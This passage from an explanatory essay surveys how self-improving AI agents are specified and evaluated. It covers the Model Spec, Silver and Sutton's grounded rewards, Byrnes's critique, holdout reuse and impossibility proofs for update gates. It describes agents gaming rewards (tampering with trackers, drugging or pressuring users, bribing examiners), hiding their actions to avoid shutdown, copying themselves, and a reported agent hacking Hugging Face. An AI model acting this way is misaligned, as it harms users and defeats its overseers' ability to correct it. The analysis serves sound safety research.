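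In OpenAI's Model Spec, when policies or instructions conflict, the one with the higher authority level takes precedence. *Our approach to the model spec* gives two examples. A model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, because that would break a hard rule, which neither users nor developers can override. But if a user asks the model to roast them, it should generally do so, because the policy against abuse has less authority than the user's request. The October 2025 version of the spec already combined fixed rules with defaults that users or developers could override (OpenAI, 2025).

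Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy essentially unchanged. The Spec is still the only source of instructions at the highest level, called root. However, the principle of controlling and communicating side effects moved down to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though it may make little difference in practice.

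OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, which gives users more authority over how a model writes. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI reasoned that the right style depends on a person's language, culture and habits. Users can also ask for a one-sided political answer, but the model should not give one just because it infers that they would like it.

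Several examples in the new Spec concern an agent acting on someone's behalf. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one in which a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. The user's authority over his booking therefore doesn't include having the model deceive the airline.

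In another example, a user has asked the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse, and later wants a chocolate fondant. The model asks him once to confirm, and places the order if he does. In a conflict much like Alice's over the burger, it therefore follows the later wish. Under the Spec, the model should help people reflect, but should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually want as their decision.

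The document describes an aspiration, and OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect it (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*). Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they are little help with hard cases. The invented death may be one of the obvious examples, since almost any rule would forbid it.

Anthropic's equivalent is a written constitution for its model Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. Rules of precedence probably make it easier to predict whose instruction the model will follow, while an appeal to character leaves more to the model's judgement when no rule applies. The support company would find precedence easier to test. It could have staff pose as customers who claim a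 manager has approved a refund, and count how often the agent issues it.

The versions that a company's improvement loop keeps depend on the company's evaluator, not on either document. If the support company's evaluator uses only customer ratings, the loop can select an agent that pleases customers by breaking the chain of command.

### Asking the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec. OpenAI changed parts of it in response to the disagreements and published the survey data.

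The survey influenced the document, but the participants were only advisers, and OpenAI still decided which disagreements to act on. Changing the text also doesn't guarantee that the models will change.

The sample was small for a product with hundreds of millions of users. A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate an overall percentage to within about three points, but it would include only about ten people from a group that makes up 1% of users, too few to measure that group's views. If OpenAI had followed the majority on every question, it would also have faced the problems of pooling.

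A smaller company can make such an exercise more binding by committing in advance to act on the result. The support company could show 200 randomly chosen customers some real conversations with the names removed, and ask whether the agent should process a cancellation before offering a discount. It could announce beforehand that it will change the rule if 60% say yes. Customers can't use such a vote to settle legal questions or waive someone else's privacy.

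### Silver and Sutton's proposal

Specifications and surveys record what people think of an action before anyone sees its results. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue for relying much less on such opinions and propose that agents learn mainly from what happens after they act.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses the term *human prejudgement* for the usual method, in which an expert judges whether an agent's action is good. The paper claims that this usually puts a ceiling on performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. For example, if a health agent finds an exercise plan that works better than any its rater knows, the rater may mark it down, and training will then discourage it.

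Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof, a system that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs derived from human work, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also argue that an agent trained on human reasoning 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms. People got beyond Newton by running experiments and revising their principles, and Silver and Sutton think agents will have to do the same.

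They want to replace prejudgement with *grounded rewards*, which measure an action's consequences. Their examples include exam results, carbon dioxide levels, profit and the strength of a material. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, whereas an expert who approves the recipe is only predicting that it will.

A single signal isn't enough for a general assistant, since different users want different things. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest computing the reward with a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. If the user asks for help learning Spanish, it might return exam results.

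The user's satisfaction then corrects the network. This creates two levels of optimisation, which in simplified form are

- lower level: π_w = the policy that earns the most reward under r_w
- upper level: w* = the settings w for which the user is most satisfied with π_w

where r_w is the reward network with settings w. The agent does most of its learning at the lower level, from plentiful measurements. The upper level needs only occasional feedback.

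Here is how this could work for fitness, using invented numbers. Each entry is a plan's weekly improvement in comparable units, and a lower resting heart rate counts as an improvement.

| Plan | Heart rate | Sleep | Steps | Reward, equal weights | Reward, sleep counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard daily runs | +2 | −2 | +5 | 5 | 1 |
| Moderate walks | +1 | +1 | +2 | 4 | 6 |

With equal weights, the agent recommends hard runs. When the user reports exhaustion after two weeks, the upper level triples the weight on sleep, and the agent switches to walks. Nobody had to judge either plan in advance, and one complaint changed how the agent interprets thousands of measurements.

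Silver and Sutton see an adjustable reward as a safety benefit. In a well-known thought experiment, an agent told to make paperclips uses up all of Earth's resources. They suggest that signs of human concern could change the reward before that happened, much as people revise a colleague's targets when they notice the colleague gaming them. They accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods. But they think real-world trials take so long that they may naturally slow self-improvement.

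The argument for a ceiling is most convincing where consequences arrive quickly and a machine can measure them exactly. AlphaProof had a proof checker, so it is a poor guide to customer support. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement-learning systems did not move from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. Judging by consequences can also miss problems that prejudgement would catch. If the support agent lies to a customer about her contract and she never finds out, the measured outcomes may not get worse, but a supervisor who read the reply would object.

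Silver and Sutton take nearly the opposite position to MONA, which bases rewards on an overseer's forecast and hides the result. They want agents to find effective strategies that people don't yet understand, while MONA treats such strategies as a danger.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement-learning agents, pointed out this contrast in his response, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful future AI will consist of such agents, but argues that nobody knows how to write a reward that would make them safe.

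He begins with the fitness reward. If "steps" means steps recorded by a wearable tracker, the agent can raise its reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also force the user to exercise, or drug him to make him sleep more. An agent with five years to improve a Spanish exam result might accumulate money in case it became useful, or bribe the examiner. These are cases of reward hacking by an agent far more capable than those in the experiments described so far.

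Byrnes argues that user satisfaction doesn't solve this, because the agent can influence that signal too. An agent rewarded for positive feedback could gain by pressuring people into giving it, or by changing what pleases them.

He then considers the two levels, though he admits he may have misread a brief description. As he understands it, the upper level chooses how to weight perhaps 100 measured signals. He calls the set of available weightings "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every one of them would reward dangerous behaviour when a powerful agent maximised it, he argues, a clever way of choosing between them would not help.

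Silver and Sutton could answer that their network receives the agent's whole interaction with the user and isn't limited to a fixed list of weights. Byrnes's challenge would still apply to this larger set of rewards, since he asks them to specify how the network would be trained in enough detail for others to look for loopholes.

His other main argument concerns correction by trial and error, in which developers switch off an agent they don't like and change its reward. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and to keep producing impressive and profitable systems, but to fail suddenly once an agent reaches some level of capability. An agent that plans well enough would treat being switched off as an obstacle to its goal, and might hide what it was doing until nobody could stop it.

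Even a perfect reward might not be enough. Reinforcement-learning agents usually choose plans with a value function, whose predictions may be wrong for plans unlike those it was trained on. The reward corrects the value function only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was for the agent to copy itself to another computer. Byrnes compares this with people who avoid an addictive drug although taking it would be intensely rewarding. They act on their learned values rather than the reward, which is good for them but would worry a designer who relied on the reward to control an agent.

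These arguments rightly place the burden of proof on Silver and Sutton, who offer no reward that would withstand them. The arguments don't show how likely a given agent is to find the dangerous plans. Much of the case, like the theorem on hackable proxies, concerns what strong optimisation could do. A support agent also lacks the physical power over users that some of Byrnes's examples require, though it could talk customers out of cancelling.

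CNA reports OpenAI's disclosure that an autonomous agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing in 2026. According to CNA, the case highlighted how advanced models can break rules while pursuing the goals they were given. This supports Byrnes's first concern, but people found out what the agent had done, so it is not an example of the undetected deception he fears most.

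### Answers to Byrnes

Silver had given part of an answer in a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, saying that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and change its combination of signals before it did too much harm. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that a powerful agent could suppress or fake the signs of distress.

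A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that reward hacking damages capabilities as well as safety. An agent rewarded for research papers that impress its judges may learn to write impressive papers whose methods don't work. Developers might therefore have to solve reward hacking before they could build extremely capable agents, and the solution might then help with safety.

Byrnes answered that developers could avoid the problem without solving it. They could give people a reward button and tell them to press it only when sure of the result, for example after the agent's profits had reached a bank account and a waiting period had passed. The commenter objected that human checking would remove most of the value of automation. Byrnes replied that the agent would still do all the work and people would only judge the result, much as they can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing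 how to make one.

He thinks the button would stop working once an agent became able to seize it. He also thinks it would never work for research on AI safety, because experts in that field are often convinced by wrong arguments, and the agent would learn to be convincing.

Another commenter expected fixes for reward hacking to work in every case developers test and then fail in more extreme ones. On this view, the timing of the failure matters because it would be dangerous if agents could automate AI research in general but the fixes failed before agents could automate the research that makes them safe.

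A third suggested that training might give an agent a loose collection of habits instead of a deliberate plan to obtain reward. Byrnes thinks the agent would behave just as callously. But because people also learn from rewards and many of them are kind, he guesses that a suitable reward function exists, and he is trying to find one.

The reply about the reward button applies well to the support company. The company can verify that a customer renewed, so a loop can get steadily better at producing renewals. It is much harder to verify that the agent treated the customer honestly. The loop could therefore improve renewals quickly without improving honesty at all, and the company could not tell this from the rising renewals.

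### What the proposal leaves open

Silver and Sutton describe their idea as a sketch of one possible approach, so it naturally lacks an algorithm. The harder omissions concern authority.

Their examples each involve one user whose goal mainly affects that user. The support agent serves both the company that pays for it and customers whose interests conflict with the company's. If the customer's satisfaction sits at the upper level, the reward will drift towards generous refunds. If the manager's satisfaction sits there, it may drift towards making cancellation difficult. The two-level design doesn't determine whose satisfaction belongs at the upper level, or how to combine the two.

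The design also lets user satisfaction override other standards. A user who hates exercise may be happier with a plan that leaves him unfit, and his feedback will then teach the network to reward plans with less exercise. That might be right if he has changed his mind about fitness, but wrong if he is just tired today. All the problems with ratings and changing preferences recur at the upper level, where each piece of feedback affects far more of the agent's learning.

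Timing is another problem. A company that adjusts its reward every week can't wait for retention figures to show whether the last adjustment helped.

Finally, Silver and Sutton do not specify what an agent must never do, regardless of the reward, or which measurements it must not be able to alter. The support company can settle both without solving Byrnes's larger problem. It can treat some conduct as a reason to reject an update outright, and deny the agent write access to the satisfaction survey.

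### Four ways to combine standards

A company that has several standards needs a rule for combining them. The simplest is a *weighted sum*, like the one that turns rubric criteria into a reward. It makes sense if the company can measure every standard, accepts that a gain on one can make up for a loss on another, and has weights that suit every situation. Losing a little speed to gain a little clarity is reasonable, but Zhou and colleagues argue that extra helpfulness should not make a privacy violation acceptable.

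A *hard constraint* prevents that trade. The company first discards every version that exceeds a limit, then chooses the best of the rest by some other score. But the limit still relies on a measurement, which can be wrong. If a privacy check wrongly flags 0.5% of conversations, it will raise ten false alarms in a week of 2,000 conversations, and a limit of zero flagged conversations would rule out every update. Too many limits can also leave no version to choose from. Zhou and colleagues note that some formal definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied together under realistic conditions.

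With *strict priority*, the company ranks its standards and compares versions on the most important one. It looks at the next standard only if there is a tie. Exact ties are rare with numerical scores, so in practice the lower standards almost never count. Treating small differences as ties creates another problem. Suppose the company puts correct resolutions first, ignores differences of less than one point and breaks ties by ratings:

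| Version | Correct resolutions | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90.0% | 80% |
| B | 90.8% | 75% |
| C | 91.6% | 70% |

A beats B on ratings, B beats C on ratings, and C beats A on resolutions. A self-improvement loop could replace C with B, B with A, and A with C forever, and each replacement would count as an improvement. A rule that produces this cycle violates transitivity, one of the conditions for expressing a goal as a reward.

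Zhou and colleagues propose *choice by context*, in which the system first works out which standards apply to the situation, which of them are constraints, whose interests count and how uncertain it is. It then chooses an action, which may be to refuse or to pass the matter to a person.

They support this with a short proof. Suppose two customers ask for a refund to a new bank card, and the agent can either pay or ask for identification. Each action gets the same scores for helpfulness, speed and cost in both cases. But only the first customer has already proved who she is, so the agent should pay her and ask the second for identification. A weighted sum of those scores must rank the two actions the same way both times, so it gets one case wrong whatever the weights.

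The proof is simple, since no formula can give different answers to identical inputs, but it shows that the problem is in the inputs. Adding a score for whether the agent has verified the customer's identity will therefore help, while changing the weights won't. Zhou and colleagues accept that a single number can work once it includes everything that determines which constraints apply.

They also define when a single number is good enough. It must rank actions much as the responsible people would, and choosing the highest-scoring action must rarely break a constraint. Neither property may get much worse under stress, such as when users try to trick the system. The company has to choose the thresholds. If it tolerates violations in 0.1% of conversations, it allows about two a week.

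Choosing the standard by context fits the widest range of cases but is the hardest to build, because something has to recognise the context. A model that does this is another evaluator that can be wrong. An agent under training might learn to make an unverified customer look verified, and the constraint would then never apply.

### One update, four verdicts

Suppose an update makes the support agent grant refunds that nobody has authorised. In a test, positive ratings rise by 10 percentage points and correct resolutions fall by 4. With 2,000 conversations a week, that means 80 more incorrect resolutions. If these are all unauthorised refunds, averaging $40 each, the company loses $3,200 a week.

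With equal weights, the change in the sum is

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = +3

so the loop accepts the update. Giving more weight to correct resolutions helps less than one might expect. With weights of 0.7 for resolutions and 0.3 for ratings, the update still gains 0.2 points. The weight on resolutions has to exceed about 0.71 before the sum rejects it.

The company could instead subtract a penalty of 0.75 points for each percentage point of conversations with an unauthorised refund. This update would then lose a net 3 points. But an update with the same refunds and a 20-point rise in ratings would still come out 5 points ahead. With any finite penalty, the loop will accept updates that breach policy if they raise ratings enough.

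Both updates fail a limit of two unauthorised refunds per 2,000 conversations, however much customers like them. Under strict priority, the original update fails if correct resolutions rank first and passes if ratings do.

Choice by context also rules it out, but can preserve some of what customers liked. If a supervisor has approved refunds for everyone affected by Tuesday's outage, the agent should pay those customers at once. It can ask a supervisor about the others and tell those customers when to expect an answer. An update that taught the agent to do this might raise ratings without breaking policy.

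The support company probably needs limits on conduct that no gain can excuse, a weighted sum for ordinary trade-offs, and a person to decide cases that the rules don't cover.

### An objective statement for the support agent

The invented company could put its decisions on one page:

- *Aim.* Customers get a correct solution to their problem, understand what they are paying for, and stay because the service is useful to them.
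- *Authority.* The law comes first, then the model developer's fixed rules, then company policy, then the customer's request. Customers decide about their own plans. A supervisor may approve a refund outside the policy, one case or one incident at a time. The agent may request approval but never grant it.
- *Signals for choosing updates.* A program compares refunds and account changes with the records, and staff read 50 random conversations a week to confirm that the agent solved the problem. A survey of randomly chosen customers measures satisfaction, and staff follow up until most have answered.
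- *Signals for checking the aim.* After six months, staff ask a sample of customers whether they are glad of what the agent did. Twice a year, the company compares 90-day retention between versions. Neither result enters the agent's training.
- *Limits.* The company rejects an update if the test shows more than two unauthorised refunds per 2,000 conversations. It also rejects one after a single confirmed case of revealing another customer's data, misstating a price or making an offer before carrying out a requested cancellation.
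- *Combination.* Among updates that meet every limit, the score is 0.7 × correct resolutions + 0.3 × satisfaction.
- *Known gaps.* The team wrote this page after reading tickets about passwords, double charges and cancellations. The agent passes a bereavement, a threat of legal action or any other unfamiliar case to a person.
- *Changes.* The head of support may propose a change, and the finance manager and privacy officer must both approve it. A panel of customers comments first on any change to the limits. The agent may report a problem with this page, but it cannot edit the page, the checks or the records they use. Each change carries a date and a reason, and staff rescore the current version of the agent before comparing it with a new one.

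## Deciding whether an update is an improvement

The objective statement defines what the invented company means by "better". Each week, the company still has to decide whether a particular update is better, using a limited number of test cases.

### The steps in order

Kargwal, in *Self-improving agents*, a guide from a company that sells evaluation software, recommends most of the steps below:

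1. *Fix a baseline.* Save a complete copy of the current version, including its instructions, tools and memory. Choose the tests and the pass mark before anyone has seen the update's results.
2. *Repeat the runs.* Run the old and new versions several times on the same cases.
3. *Test on unseen cases.* Use cases that played no part in producing the update.
4. *Check for regressions.* Rerun cases that the old version handled well, and test every limit in the objective statement.
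5. *Release in stages.* Give the update to a small random share of customers first.
6. *Keep a way back.* Keep the old version ready to run, and decide in advance which results will bring it back.

Kargwal asks for more evidence as a change becomes harder to undo. An edit to the instructions needs repeated comparisons, a regression check and a rollback plan. A change to code, model weights or permissions also needs isolated testing, an evaluator independent of the system, a staged release and a named person who can reverse it. This advice is sensible, but it comes from a vendor and is not a measured result.

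Both versions should be tested on the same cases, so that the comparison depends only on the cases where their results differ. Suppose the old support agent solves 160 of 200 cases and the new one solves 168. If each was tested on a different 200 cases, the gap of 4 percentage points would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 3.8 points, so it could easily be luck. Now suppose both were tested on the same 200 cases and got the same result on 180, and the new version solved 14 of the other 20, while the old one solved the remaining 6. If the versions were equally good, the new one would solve at least 14 of those 20 only about 6% of the time, so this is better evidence of an improvement, though still not conclusive.

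Somebody should read the six cases that the new version lost (the regressions). If all six involve customers who share an account, the company may prefer the old version despite the net gain.

### What a single run can hide

Repeating runs matters even more when the agent carries something over from one task to the next. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested two methods in which a web-browsing agent writes notes after each task and consults them later. Agent Workflow Memory stores procedures that worked, while ReasoningBank stores general lessons from successes and failures.

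Each memory method was run three times and compared with the same agent without a memory. With memory, results varied more between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons, less in five and equally in two. On 180 tasks involving GitLab, a site for managing code, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. A chance event early in a run changes the agent's notes, which then change how it handles later tasks. Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, and both methods were compared with the same baseline runs, so 17 out of 24 is weaker evidence than it looks.

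Task order made a larger difference. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 browsing tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points when the tasks came in their usual order, but the gain was not statistically significant. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the agent did 4.5 points worse with ReasoningBank than without a memory. The usual order works as a hidden curriculum because parts of the benchmark run from easy to hard. In those parts, the agent without a memory solved about 75% of the early tasks and under 40% of the later ones.

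Ye and colleagues read the notes to find out what went wrong. Some recommended programming interfaces that the agent couldn't use. Others came from tasks on a map website that was slow to load, where the agent had estimated distances with a formula for the shortest path across a sphere. The estimate was sometimes close enough to pass, so the agent recorded the trick and used it more and more, especially in runs where the note appeared early. Giving the note-writing step the scoring criteria, error messages and a list of impossible actions recovered 31% of the lost performance, but the agent still did worse than without a memory. The notes were based on the true result of each task, so an AI judge's mistakes can't explain the problem.

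For an acceptance gate, one run of a loop that edits its own memory is therefore a single observation, however many tasks the run contains. The support company should restart such a loop several times and shuffle the tickets each time, because customers don't arrive in order of difficulty.

### The lucky winner

A loop usually tests many candidates and keeps the best, which introduces an error even when every test is fair. Suppose it produces 100 candidates that all truly solve 50% of tasks, and tests each of them on 100 tasks. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of

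√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 tasks

The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 62%. On fresh tasks it falls back to about 50%. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and its size depends on how many candidates there are and how long the test is:

| Candidates, all truly at 50% | Winner's score on 100 tasks | Winner's score on 1,000 tasks |
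|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 52% |
| 100 | 62% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 55% |

Making the test ten times longer reduces the error more than cutting the number of candidates from 100 to ten. Real candidates are often variants of one agent, succeeding and failing on many of the same tasks, which makes the error smaller than in the table.

The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of tasks and measure it once on another. The second score is unbiased but may still be imprecise. On 100 fresh tasks, an agent whose true success rate is 50% will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time.

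The same error builds up over time. If a gate accepts a worthless update 5% of the time, a company that tests one worthless update a week will accept two or three a year on average.

### How a held-out set wears out

Few companies can afford a new test set for every decision, so they keep reusing one hidden set, although each score reveals a little about it. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how far this can go, using machine-learning competitions in which people submit predicted labels and receive a score. Their attack needs no knowledge of the problem:

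1. Submit many sets of random yes-or-no guesses.
2. Keep the sets that score better than half.
3. For each label, submit the majority vote of the sets that remain.

Each remaining set matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, the final score would be about 61% by a rough calculation, compared with 50% on any other data. An improvement loop that keeps every change with a slightly higher score and then combines the changes does much the same thing, even if nobody plans an attack.

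Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, got a similar result from an ordinary-looking analysis. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. They picked attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier can be expected to beat 50% on new data with random labels. The score was inflated because they used the held-out set both to pick the attributes and to grade the classifier.

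### Two ways to make it last

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Suppose the support company sets the margin at 2 points and the best score so far is 80%. The Ladder reports 80% for candidates that score 79.5%, 81.2% and 81.9%. It reports 82% for a candidate that scores 82.5%, because it also rounds new scores to a multiple of the margin.

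This works because the best score can only rise a limited number of times, so the hidden set reveals little however many candidates the loop submits. With k submissions and n hidden cases, the Ladder's worst-case error grows in proportion to

(log k / n)^(1/3)

while the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 therefore multiplies the ordinary error by ten and the Ladder's by about 1.3.

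Another version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically. It compares each candidate with the previous best on every test case, and requires a gain larger than one standard error of the difference. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic, and it is fairly lenient. They applied it to 1,785 submissions from a real competition and got almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so this result shows only that the Ladder does no harm when it isn't needed. In their simulated attack, the Ladder kept the error small, while the ordinary leaderboard's score was badly inflated.

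Competitors can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee in which the number of hidden cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A loop with ten branches that each keep their own best score is much like a competitor with ten accounts.

The *reusable holdout* of Dwork and colleagues uses an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares a candidate's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are within a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds random noise to the threshold. When the budget runs out, Thresholdout stops returning scores and the analyst needs new data.

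In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%, although Dwork and colleagues used lower settings than their proof requires. In theory, the number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of that size, as *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out. A loop that often produces overfitted candidates would quickly reach that second limit.

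The Ladder and the reusable holdout also depend on the hidden cases resembling the ones the agent will handle. The support company's products change, and it gets 2,000 new conversations a week, so it would do better to replace its hidden cases regularly. This would mainly take staff time to decide the right answers. The two methods are more useful where new cases are expensive, as in medical diagnosis.

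### Releasing an update and taking it back

Suppose the company gives an update to 5% of its customers for a week, or about 100 conversations. A fault that affects one conversation in 50 will probably occur at least once. For a fault that affects one in 1,000, the chance is only 10%, and giving the update to a quarter of customers for the week raises it to 39%. A small release therefore protects against common faults, provided somebody notices them, but not against rare ones.

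The company can restore the old instructions in minutes, but it may not be able to undo what the new version did. If the new version wrote notes to a shared memory, the company has to restore the old notes too, or the old version will act on the new ones. Refunds and emails can't be taken back. During the trial, the company could have a supervisor confirm each refund and account closure before it takes effect.

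### Why no automatic gate is perfect

It is natural to ask whether enough testing could produce an automatic gate that is always right. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that it could not, if agents can be arbitrary programs. They write p for the current agent, q for the proposed one and J for the true score, which need not be something a computer can calculate. The gate V(p, q) must always finish and return 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". They define two properties:

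- *Soundness*: if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p). The gate never accepts an update that isn't an improvement.
- *Completeness*: if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1. The gate never rejects an update that is an improvement.

For the proof, they use a very simple true score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and prints 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose some gate V is both sound and complete. Let p be a program that prints 0, so that J(p) = 0, and let q be a program that does the following:

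1. Run V(p, q), to find out whether the gate would accept q.
2. If the answer is "accept", print 0.
3. If the answer is "reject", print 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a classical result in logic, guarantees that a program like q, which refers to itself, exists. Since the gate always finishes, q always prints something. If the gate accepts q, then q prints 0 and is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q prints 1 and is better than p, so the gate is not complete.

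The argument applies to any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues also prove that no procedure can meet the weaker requirement of finding one improvement among the proposals whenever there is one, even if it can read the code that generates the proposals.

They acknowledge that the result for gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, which showed in 1953 that no general procedure can decide what programs do. They add an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, the result about searching, and an account of which restrictions restore the guarantees.

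#### Randomness, secrecy and human review

A gate that flips coins can't be right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair of programs, even though q can't predict its verdict. If such a gate existed, a deterministic program could run it under every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority verdict. That program would always be right, which the theorem rules out.

Even if the gate is secret, a candidate that defeats it still exists, so the guarantee is still false. Secrecy makes that candidate harder for a system to construct, but it becomes less effective over time, because a system that sees which updates pass, or reads the reviewer's comments, can gradually learn to predict the gate. If the gate changes over time, some candidate still defeats each version.

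The theorem covers only procedures that a computer can carry out from start to finish, so it doesn't cover human review. People can still misjudge updates, and someone who believes that human judgement is a kind of computation could object that the same limit applies to people. Human review still has a practical advantage, because a program can't run its human reviewer as a subroutine.

### Bounded tests and slow drift

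The guarantees hold again if the gate considers a fixed number of candidates and scores each one only on what it does before a timeout. The gate can then run every candidate until it finishes or times out. Moser and colleagues prove that this procedure never accepts a candidate that fails to raise the measured score, and always finds one that raises it if any candidate does.

The trick from the proof no longer works, because the gate runs each candidate up to the timeout and so takes longer than the timeout. A candidate that ran the whole gate as its first step would time out and score 0.

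But the guarantee covers only the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that all pass the gate while the agent gets worse. Take ten tasks and an agent that solves all of them, but always after the timeout. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one task and unable to solve another:

| Accepted updates | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too late to count | Not solved | True score |
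|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5 and the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. No candidate referred to the gate or tried to fool it.

Moser and colleagues conclude from this that the limit should stay fixed for everyday decisions, with occasional re-evaluations on a larger budget. The company has to include old versions in those re-evaluations. If it retested only the fifth update with unlimited time, the update would score 5, the same as before, and nothing would look wrong. The loss appears only when the company also retests the original agent, which scores 10. It therefore needs to keep several old versions in working order, not just the previous one.

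Less frequent tests could give the support agent more time. A weekly test might count a case as solved only if the agent finishes within ten minutes, while a quarterly test allows a whole day and includes billing disputes that need several exchanges. The twice-yearly retention comparison extends the limit to 90 days. It is still unclear how fast drift can grow if a system adapts to the re-evaluation schedule, so varying the timing may help.

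#### What a worst-case theorem means in practice

The impossibility result rules out only a gate that is both sound and complete for every possible program. It doesn't imply that a typical gate fails often, or that self-improvement can't happen. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Verifier errors in real test suites have much simpler causes than self-reference, such as a test that requires a particular function name.

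The theorem is still useful because it shows that no amount of work on an automatic gate will eliminate both kinds of error, so the company should decide which kind it would rather make. It can accept an update to the agent's greeting on modest evidence, since a mistake there does little harm. It should reject an update to refund permissions when in doubt, even though it will lose some good updates this way.

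The drift result applies more directly to ordinary systems, because nearly every loop has a time limit and the example needs no adversary. However, Moser and colleagues built the ten-task series by hand, so although it proves that a bounded gate permits this kind of decline, it doesn't show that real updates often cause it.

### Demanding a proof

The Gödel machine is the classic design for a gate that gives up completeness to keep soundness. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that starts with an ordinary problem-solving method and a proof-searching routine. Its axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what the designers know about the environment, and the utility to maximise, such as expected total reward over its lifetime. The program rewrites itself only after proving that making the change now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.

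Leaving the code alone includes the option of continuing to search for a better change, so a proof has to show that the rewrite is better than waiting, not just better than the current version. Schmidhuber concludes that each accepted rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms, the available resources and the initial search method. Under these conditions, the machine can't accept a small gain that rules out a larger one.

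A self-improving system that requires proof before each update must reject every improvement it can't prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove, and some of these may be about useful rewrites. A real machine will also miss improvements whose proofs are too long to find in the time it has.

Moser and colleagues show that a gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. A program could generate proofs one after another and so list every update that the gate would accept. No program could list every true improvement, because that would sometimes require confirming that an old version never finishes running. The list of acceptable updates must therefore leave out some improvements, and it must leave out infinitely many because a program could complete the list if only a finite number were missing.

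Schmidhuber plays down this limit, arguing that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people can't do much about it either. That seems hasty, since people adopt most software updates based on tests, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. The guarantee also holds only if the axioms are accurate. Nobody can write axioms for how customers will react to a shorter reply, so the support company can't prove that an update will make them stay. But it could require proof of a narrower claim, such as that the refund tool never pays more than $50 without a supervisor's approval.

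### An attempt to monitor drift

When a system can't prove that an update is an improvement, it can at least measure how much it has changed. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of safeguards on Qwen3-8B, a small language model that revised its answer to each of 189 tasks over up to 20 cycles. The tasks came in equal numbers from benchmarks of programming, grade-school maths and truthfulness.

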